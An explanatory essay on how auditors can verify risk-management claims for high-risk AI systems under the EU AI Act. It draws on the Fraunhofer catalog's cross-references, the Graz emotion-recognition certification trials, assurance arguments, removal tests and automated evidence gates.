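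Legal scholars disagree about how much cost may count under Article 9. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, but the final text dropped that standard. Some scholars conclude that providers may weigh the cost of a further measure against the harm it would prevent. Others doubt that a system's overall usefulness can justify its risks, though the EU rules for medical devices allow this. If cost does count, Article 9 is more lenient than the catalog, whose final rules excuse a non-negligible risk only when dimensions conflict.

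These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the original dates partly because the technical standards were late.

The standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, is still a draft. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists 11 November 2026 as the end of the public comment period in Germany, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. If the standard is published then, providers of credit-scoring software will have about eight months before their duties start.

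Like Article 9, the draft separates the two tests, with one process for setting criteria for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. Its definition of harm also answers part of Kaminski's objection, because it includes interference with fundamental rights even when the person suffers no other damage or does not notice. Severity need not be a number, and the draft distinguishes rights that nobody may ever limit from rights that the law allows others to limit under certain conditions.

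Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify what levels are acceptable. It defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", which gives a lender little help in choosing between 5 and 10 wrongful refusals per 10,000 applications. Two lenders with the same software could choose different limits and disagree on whether its risk is acceptable.

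## What an auditor can and cannot verify

A lender that calls its residual risk acceptable still has to convince people who did not build the software. An auditor usually gets documents and perhaps some access to the system. Five checks determine whether that is enough. The table applies them to the face recognition service, which limits each customer to 1,000 images a day.

| Check | What must hold | Example |
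|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Every claim leads to evidence | The claim that copying the model takes 60 days leads to a test report |
| Coverage | The file deals with every relevant risk | It includes the reconstruction of faces as well as the theft of the model |
| Fit | The evidence suits each risk that cites it | The claim about faces rests on a test of face reconstruction |
| Attribution | The developer can credit an effect to a measure | The attack failed because of the limit, and would have succeeded without it |
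| Change | A changed measure triggers a review wherever the file cites it | Raising the limit to 5,000 reopens all five data protection entries that refer to it |

An auditor can check traceability just by following references. Coverage is harder to check because the auditor can compare the file only with a list of known risks. Checking fit requires someone who understands the attack or failure in question, and checking attribution usually requires new tests.

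*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) explains that a high-risk system's technical documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Vague legal wording makes this difficult. In a literature survey by Kosenkov and colleagues, 255 studies reported challenges in making software comply with regulations, and 96 of them cited abstract rules as a challenge.

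The usual remedy is to break legal duties down in steps. According to *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), engineers have to turn each legal duty into a general requirement, refine that into requirements they can test, and link these to the design, the code and the evidence. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* provides a ready-made map that breaks 11 requirements into 48 smaller ones and links them to 66 verification activities. An auditor can use such a map to look for untested requirements, but not to determine whether the tests suited a particular system or what the results were.

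### Two assessments of an art installation

In the art installation RIOT, a visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam records their face. Software classifies the visitor's expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify this software with the Fraunhofer catalog.

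The original developers had moved on years earlier, so the researchers relied on public code, articles, videos and some answers from the lead developer. Nobody had disclosed which trained model the installation used, so the researchers assumed it was one particular network from the public code, with those four emotions. The evidence for a claim about the installation's accuracy may therefore describe a different model. An auditor who only checks that every claim has a reference would miss this.

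Autischer and colleagues found the catalog thorough but slow to use. Some questions were nearly identical, and questions about data appeared in several places. The catalog also calls for documentation and does not directly address code. This helps a company that wants to keep its code secret but makes the catalog almost unusable for a project that consists only of code. The trial ended without a positive result. Reliability needed better tests and documentation, and there were no metrics or defined groups of people for assessing fairness.

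A year later, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the software, improved it and assessed it again:

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Trainable parameters | About 1,700 | More than 300,000 |
| Image collections | 2 | 3 |
| Altered copies of each image | 28 general kinds | Fewer kinds, chosen to resemble real conditions such as dim light or head coverings |
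| What training rewards | Output pointing in the right direction (cosine proximity) | High probability for the right answer (cross-entropy) |

Accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points, but nobody can credit the gain to one measure, because the data, the architecture and the training procedure all changed together. The two accuracy figures also come from different images. The new collection includes a third source and only half as many calm faces, which could have made the test easier and inflated the gain, or made it harder and hidden part of a larger one.

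It is also uncertain how closely the reconstruction matches the original network, which had about 15,600 trainable parameters according to the 2025 paper, roughly nine times as many as the reconstruction. Autischer and colleagues treat the two as equivalent because they were studying the certification process, not the software. An auditor of a commercial product could not simply assume that equivalence.

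The confidence figures show why an auditor should check that the evidence fits the claim. The rebuilt software was right more than half the time, but its confidence was 27 percent, barely above the 25 percent of a model with no preference among the four emotions. Autischer and colleagues discovered this only by testing, because the documents gave only accuracy. They regard the rise in confidence to 78.7 percent under a new training method as an improvement in reliability. However, the old method rewarded only the direction of the output, so its numbers did not have to behave like probabilities, and the new method may have corrected this without making the answers more dependable. If the new figure is an average over all test images, the software is now overconfident, because it is right only 68.2 percent of the time. A claim that the software "knows when it is unsure" would need a test that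 compares confidence with accuracy.

### Group gaps and unexamined dimensions

The improved version recognized emotions correctly in 69.8 percent of female faces and 66.2 percent of male faces. Accuracy was nearly 70 percent for Caucasian, 67 percent for Asian and 62 percent for African-American people. It exceeded 68 percent for people under 70 but was 45.6 percent for those aged 70 or over.

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the gaps are acceptable and that the software satisfies the catalog for fairness and reliability. They report the result for older people as a limitation. They had found no more training images of this group, which is not the installation's main audience. But the software would miss their 60 percent minimum accuracy for reliability if that minimum applied to each age group. It would also miss it on blurred images, where its accuracy was 54.9 percent. The researchers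 judged software they had built themselves, which they acknowledge is weaker than an independent assessment.

An auditor would also want to know how many images each percentage represents. A result of 45.6 percent could mean 26 correct answers in 57 images, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, or 520 in 1,140, with a margin of about 3. The group labels also need checking because they come from FairFace, software that estimates race, gender and age from a photograph, and it may have put some people in the wrong group.

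The assessment covered only two of the six dimensions. The catalog allowed the researchers to skip transparency, as well as safety and security, because both rated low. Data protection rated medium, as did autonomy and control, so both should have had a full examination, but the researchers left them out for lack of time. They therefore examined 7 of the 12 risk areas the catalog required, too few for an overall verdict under its rules.

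Some cross-references now lead to empty chapters. Because security was rated low, any evidence on protecting stored webcam images belongs under data protection [DP-R-PD-ME-10], as with the patient letters. Nobody filled in that chapter either, so an auditor cannot learn from the catalog's record what happens to the images.

One improvement was to add race, gender and age labels to the images, which the researchers needed to measure the gaps between groups. The labels also attach sensitive information to pictures of real people, a possible side effect that the assessment could not detect. The risk may be small because the pictures come from existing research collections, but the data protection chapter would have been the place to weigh it.

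### Ambiguous and circular references

References can also fail when every chapter is complete. For example, the catalog gives the identifier [DP-R-BI-ME-08] to two measures, one on federated learning and one on the storage and deletion of data. The second is probably misnumbered, since it follows measures 01 to 11 in that risk area and would be expected to be 12.

Suppose a company does not use federated learning and writes "not applicable" beside [DP-R-BI-ME-08], which is also the identifier for storage and deletion. Someone compiling a list of open points could then tick off both, although nobody has explained how the company deletes licensed data when the license expires. An auditor can find duplicate identifiers by sorting a list of those used in the headings. Until Poretschkin and colleagues correct the number, the developer can avoid confusion by citing the title along with the identifier.

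A circular reference is harder to spot. In the functional safety chapter, [S-R-FS-ME-10] deals with ways of reaching a safe state, such as handing control of a car to a safety driver. The developer must show that the driver knows about this option and has learned how to respond. If the answer is already in [S-R-FS-ME-12], the developer must refer to that entry. [S-R-FS-ME-12] deals with human intervention to prevent accidents, and lets the developer refer back to [S-R-FS-ME-10] if the answer is there.

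The two entries refer to each other, but for different questions. One reference is about the driver's instruction, and the other is about whether and how a person can intervene. Each applies only if the other entry already contains the answer. A developer who follows the wording will describe the handover in one entry and the driver's training in the other, and a reader will find both.

The circle appears when the developer drops the questions. If [S-R-FS-ME-10] contains only "driver involvement: see ME-12" and [S-R-FS-ME-12] contains only "driver involvement: see ME-10", the file looks complete and nobody has described any training. To detect this, an auditor writes down a specific question, such as "how did the driver learn to take over?", and follows the references until one of three things happens:

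- The trail reaches a document, test report or process description that answers the question.
- It returns to an entry that the auditor has already visited for the same question, which makes the reference circular.
- It stops at an entry with no answer, as with the webcam images in Graz.

A program can follow thousands of these chains of references, but only if each reference specifies its question. A program given only identifiers would report the two safety entries as circular even in a sound file.

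### Models from another company

Many developers now build on a model from another company, so some of the evidence an auditor needs is not in their own files. Suppose an employer buys access to a language model to extract qualifications from job applications. The supplier may already have trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added filters for its input and output. Mock and colleagues welcome these measures but consider them insufficient, because the range of tasks the model can do is open-ended and the supplier cannot provide evidence for all of them. The employer still has to test its own use of the model.

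The employer often cannot check the supplier's claims about training data, because developers usually have no access to the data, but it can test the application on its own examples. Mock and colleagues stress that these must cover the real conditions of use. In their example, a pedestrian detector could score almost perfectly on images that contain no pedestrians. A supplier's results on general benchmarks are traceable, but they may also not reflect the employer's use, since a model that summarizes ordinary texts well may do badly on legal documents or tenders.

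Further training can also make the supplier's evidence out of date. If the employer adapts the model with past hiring decisions that favored men, the adapted model may discriminate even if the supplier's version did not. Updates from the supplier raise the same problem. Mock and colleagues want developers to plan tests to run during operation, including when the underlying model changes. The employer should therefore record exactly which version of the model produced each test result, so that an auditor can compare it with the version in service.

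Some useful tests need only inputs and outputs. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) propose one for software that turns interviews with job seekers into lists of skills. Testers replace gendered expressions in a transcript, such as pronouns or stereotyped job titles, and check whether the extracted skills change. The employer could run this test on a model it bought without knowing how the supplier trained it. The result would show whether the application treats the two transcripts differently, but not which of the supplier's measures is responsible.

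More fundamentally, auditors still lack objective, standardized measures of bias and robustness, as Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body write in *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments* (edited by Görge, Haedecke and colleagues, 2025). Auditors can assess simple rule-based systems directly. For complex models such as deep neural networks, Kuch and Kirmes recommend indirectly assessing how the company manages and monitors its AI. They call certificates for such management systems "the only trust anchor available" for these models.

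That seems to give the certificates too much weight. They can show that a company has a procedure for retesting after an update, which is useful for the change check, but they provide little evidence of whether the software overlooks the qualifications of applicants who write in a second language. Autischer and colleagues point out that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers the organization and does not establish that a particular product complies with the AI Act. The employer's own tests do provide evidence about the product, although it is incomplete.

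### Structured assurance arguments

An assurance argument sets out a claim, the steps that support it and the evidence for each step. Mock and colleagues describe proof of trustworthiness in similar terms, as a structured presentation of individual results that together are sufficient, and contrast it with mathematical proof. For the face recognition service, with the same invented figures as before, an argument could look like this:

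**Claim: nobody can reconstruct a face from the training data within 30 days.**

1. The best known attack needs 600 answers. The evidence is a dated test report.
2. One customer gets at most 1,000 answers a day. The evidence is the server's settings.
3. One person cannot open several accounts. The evidence is a test of the registration process.

Anyone who reads the first two steps together can see that the claim is false, because the attack takes less than a day. A reference to the query limit alone would have hidden this.

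Suppose the company stops returning scores for every possible answer and returns only the name of the person it recognizes. In a new test, the attack needs 90,000 answers, which would take 90 days to collect. The claim then holds, as long as the third step does too. An attacker with ten accounts would need only 9 days, so the auditor can see from the argument that the registration process needs closer examination.

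The developer chooses the claims in an assurance argument, so the argument will also omit any risk that nobody has thought of. Good writing can make thin evidence seem stronger than it is, and two auditors may disagree on whether the steps are sufficient. It helps if someone other than the writer tries to refute each step. Because this takes time, assurance arguments make most sense for claims that could lead to serious harm if they are wrong, or for evidence that the file cites for several risks.

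### Testing with one measure removed

A removal test compares the complete system with a version that lacks one measure. In the invented example of the pedestrian detector, the car has 20 collisions per 10 million kilometers with none of its three measures and, say, 3 with all of them.

| Measure | Fewer collisions when added to a car with none | More collisions when removed from a car with all three |
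|---|---|---|
| Noisy and occluded training images | 6 | 2 |
| Domain check | 0 | 5.4 |
| Stop function | 8 | 11 |

The domain check prevents no collisions on its own, but removing it from the complete car causes 5.4 more. The first column adds up to 14 fewer collisions and the second to 18.4, while the real total is 17. When measures depend on one another, no single way of dividing the total among them is correct, so a report should state which measures were in the car during the comparison.

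Removal tests can also mislead when two checks catch exactly the same dangerous inputs. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a developer might conclude that both are unnecessary. Testing every combination would reveal the mistake, but three measures require 8 versions of the system and ten require 1,024. Removing ten measures one at a time requires only 11, including the complete system. A sensible compromise is to remove measures one at a time, then remove together those that seem likely to replace each other.

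In the Graz case, a full comparison would have been feasible. If data, architecture and training procedure count as three changes, each either made or left out, there are 8 versions of a small network. The researchers could have trained each version several times and tested them all on the same images. For a large language model this would be far too expensive, and a company that buys its model cannot remove the supplier's measures, though it can still switch its own filter on and off. Tests that switch off a car's stop function belong on a closed track or in a simulation, not in traffic.

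The catalog does not require removal tests, and it even lets a developer skip a separate test of a safety measure after showing that a joint test, such as the final real-world test of the complete system, has examined the measure adequately [S-R-FS-ME-13]. Suppose the car has one check on the camera images and another on the detector's output. The car could pass the joint test even if the image check never works, because the output check stops the car each time. The easiest remedy is a log of which check gave the warning, and an auditor should ask for it before demanding new tests.

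For some measures, an auditor needs a test of how they work in combination, rather than evidence that credits a single measure. Poretschkin and colleagues note that pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes, does not usually protect people sufficiently. They require the developer to show how well it works with other measures and what gaps remain [DP-R-PD-ME-02].

### Links that software can check

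Machine-readable links let a program do the tedious part of an audit by finding duplicate identifiers, missing documents and test reports older than the model they describe. In the volume edited by Görge and colleagues, Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues describe a certification scheme that works this way. They developed it at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences with the certification company CertX.

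The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance, which are the processes, documents and technical methods that show an objective has been met. The team keeps them in Jira, a project management program, where each entry can link to the entries it depends on. A separate system monitors the model's code and data. When either changes, it retrains the model, repeats the tests and stores the results with their version. The team tried the workflow on two applications, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites.

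Retests triggered by changes to code or training data cover many changes that a person might forget to test, but a safeguard can also change when neither has changed. For example, raising the query limit changes a server setting, and replacing the guard who checks matches at the city office's entrance is a staffing decision. Neither would trigger a retest unless someone had linked it to the tests.

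The framework also changes. Its first version had 256 means of compliance for transparency and reliability, and the later one has 158 for the same two subjects. A company's old file would probably refer to entries that have moved or no longer exist, so each reference should include the framework version.

Several projects from 2026 go further and turn the requirements into automatic checks. One of them, Governance-as-Code, has 43 criteria for duties under the AI Act, and its developers tried them in two companies. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) discusses these projects and then examines when a developer may reuse existing evidence for a changed system, a question the projects leave open. The study replays 714 public data pipelines to measure how often developers fail to declare everything that this decision depends on. It also proposes a "fail-closed" gate, a check before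 release that blocks the new version if the old evidence may no longer be valid.

Undeclared inputs are a serious weakness of any automatic link, because a gate can react only to declared inputs. Suppose the group accuracies in Graz came from a program that listed the images and the model as inputs, but not the version of FairFace that supplied the labels. If a new version sorted some faces into different age groups, the old results would still appear current.

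Forster and colleagues suggest a different response to findings too minor to stop a release. Serious errors in a job seeker's profile block it until someone corrects them. Smaller ones, such as a recurring difference in how the software extracts skills from two groups, go into a log and influence the fairness limits at the next stage, when the software ranks jobs. This is still a proposal, but it would let a cross-reference affect the next decision.

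*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes three ways in which the AI Act deals with systems that change: an assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards, and an assessment of "substantial modifications". Raising a query limit may not count as a substantial modification, even though it could invalidate several claims in the file, so the developer needs a stricter internal rule for when to review entries. To test this rule, an auditor can pick a past change to a measure, list every entry that cites the measure, and check whether each was reviewed after the change. If the limit rose in March and three of the five data protection entries were last reviewed in January, the rule has failed.

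### Whether cross-references hide more than they save

The Graz trial of 2025 supports the use of cross-references. The assessors spent extra time on near-duplicate questions, and could have saved some of that time by answering one properly and referring to that answer elsewhere. A single description also prevents contradictions between chapters.

Contradictions can help an auditor find errors. If the data team writes that the training images date from 2023 and the security team writes 2021, someone will ask which is right. If the file instead describes the images once and refers to that description four times, no contradiction will reveal a wrong date.

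Poretschkin and colleagues note that the measures for personal data and for business secrets differ only slightly, and they suggest references to avoid repetition. They keep the two risk areas separate because the data may need very different levels of protection. A measure that is strong enough for a list of machine settings may therefore be too weak for medical records, and this is easy to overlook when one entry only refers to the other.

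On balance, the case for cross-references is stronger, provided they contain only facts about a measure, such as its settings, test results and test date. Each risk then needs its own sentence on whether those facts are good enough. That sentence takes little work compared with the full description, and it gives the auditor a claim to dispute.

The worst problems in Graz arose because the documents reported accuracy but left out confidence. A reader could have followed every reference correctly without discovering the omission. References still make such an omission more damaging, because every claim that cites the weak evidence is weakened too. An auditor with only a few days should therefore count how often the file cites each test report, repeat the most frequently cited test first, and then check whether that test suits the risk with the most serious possible harm.
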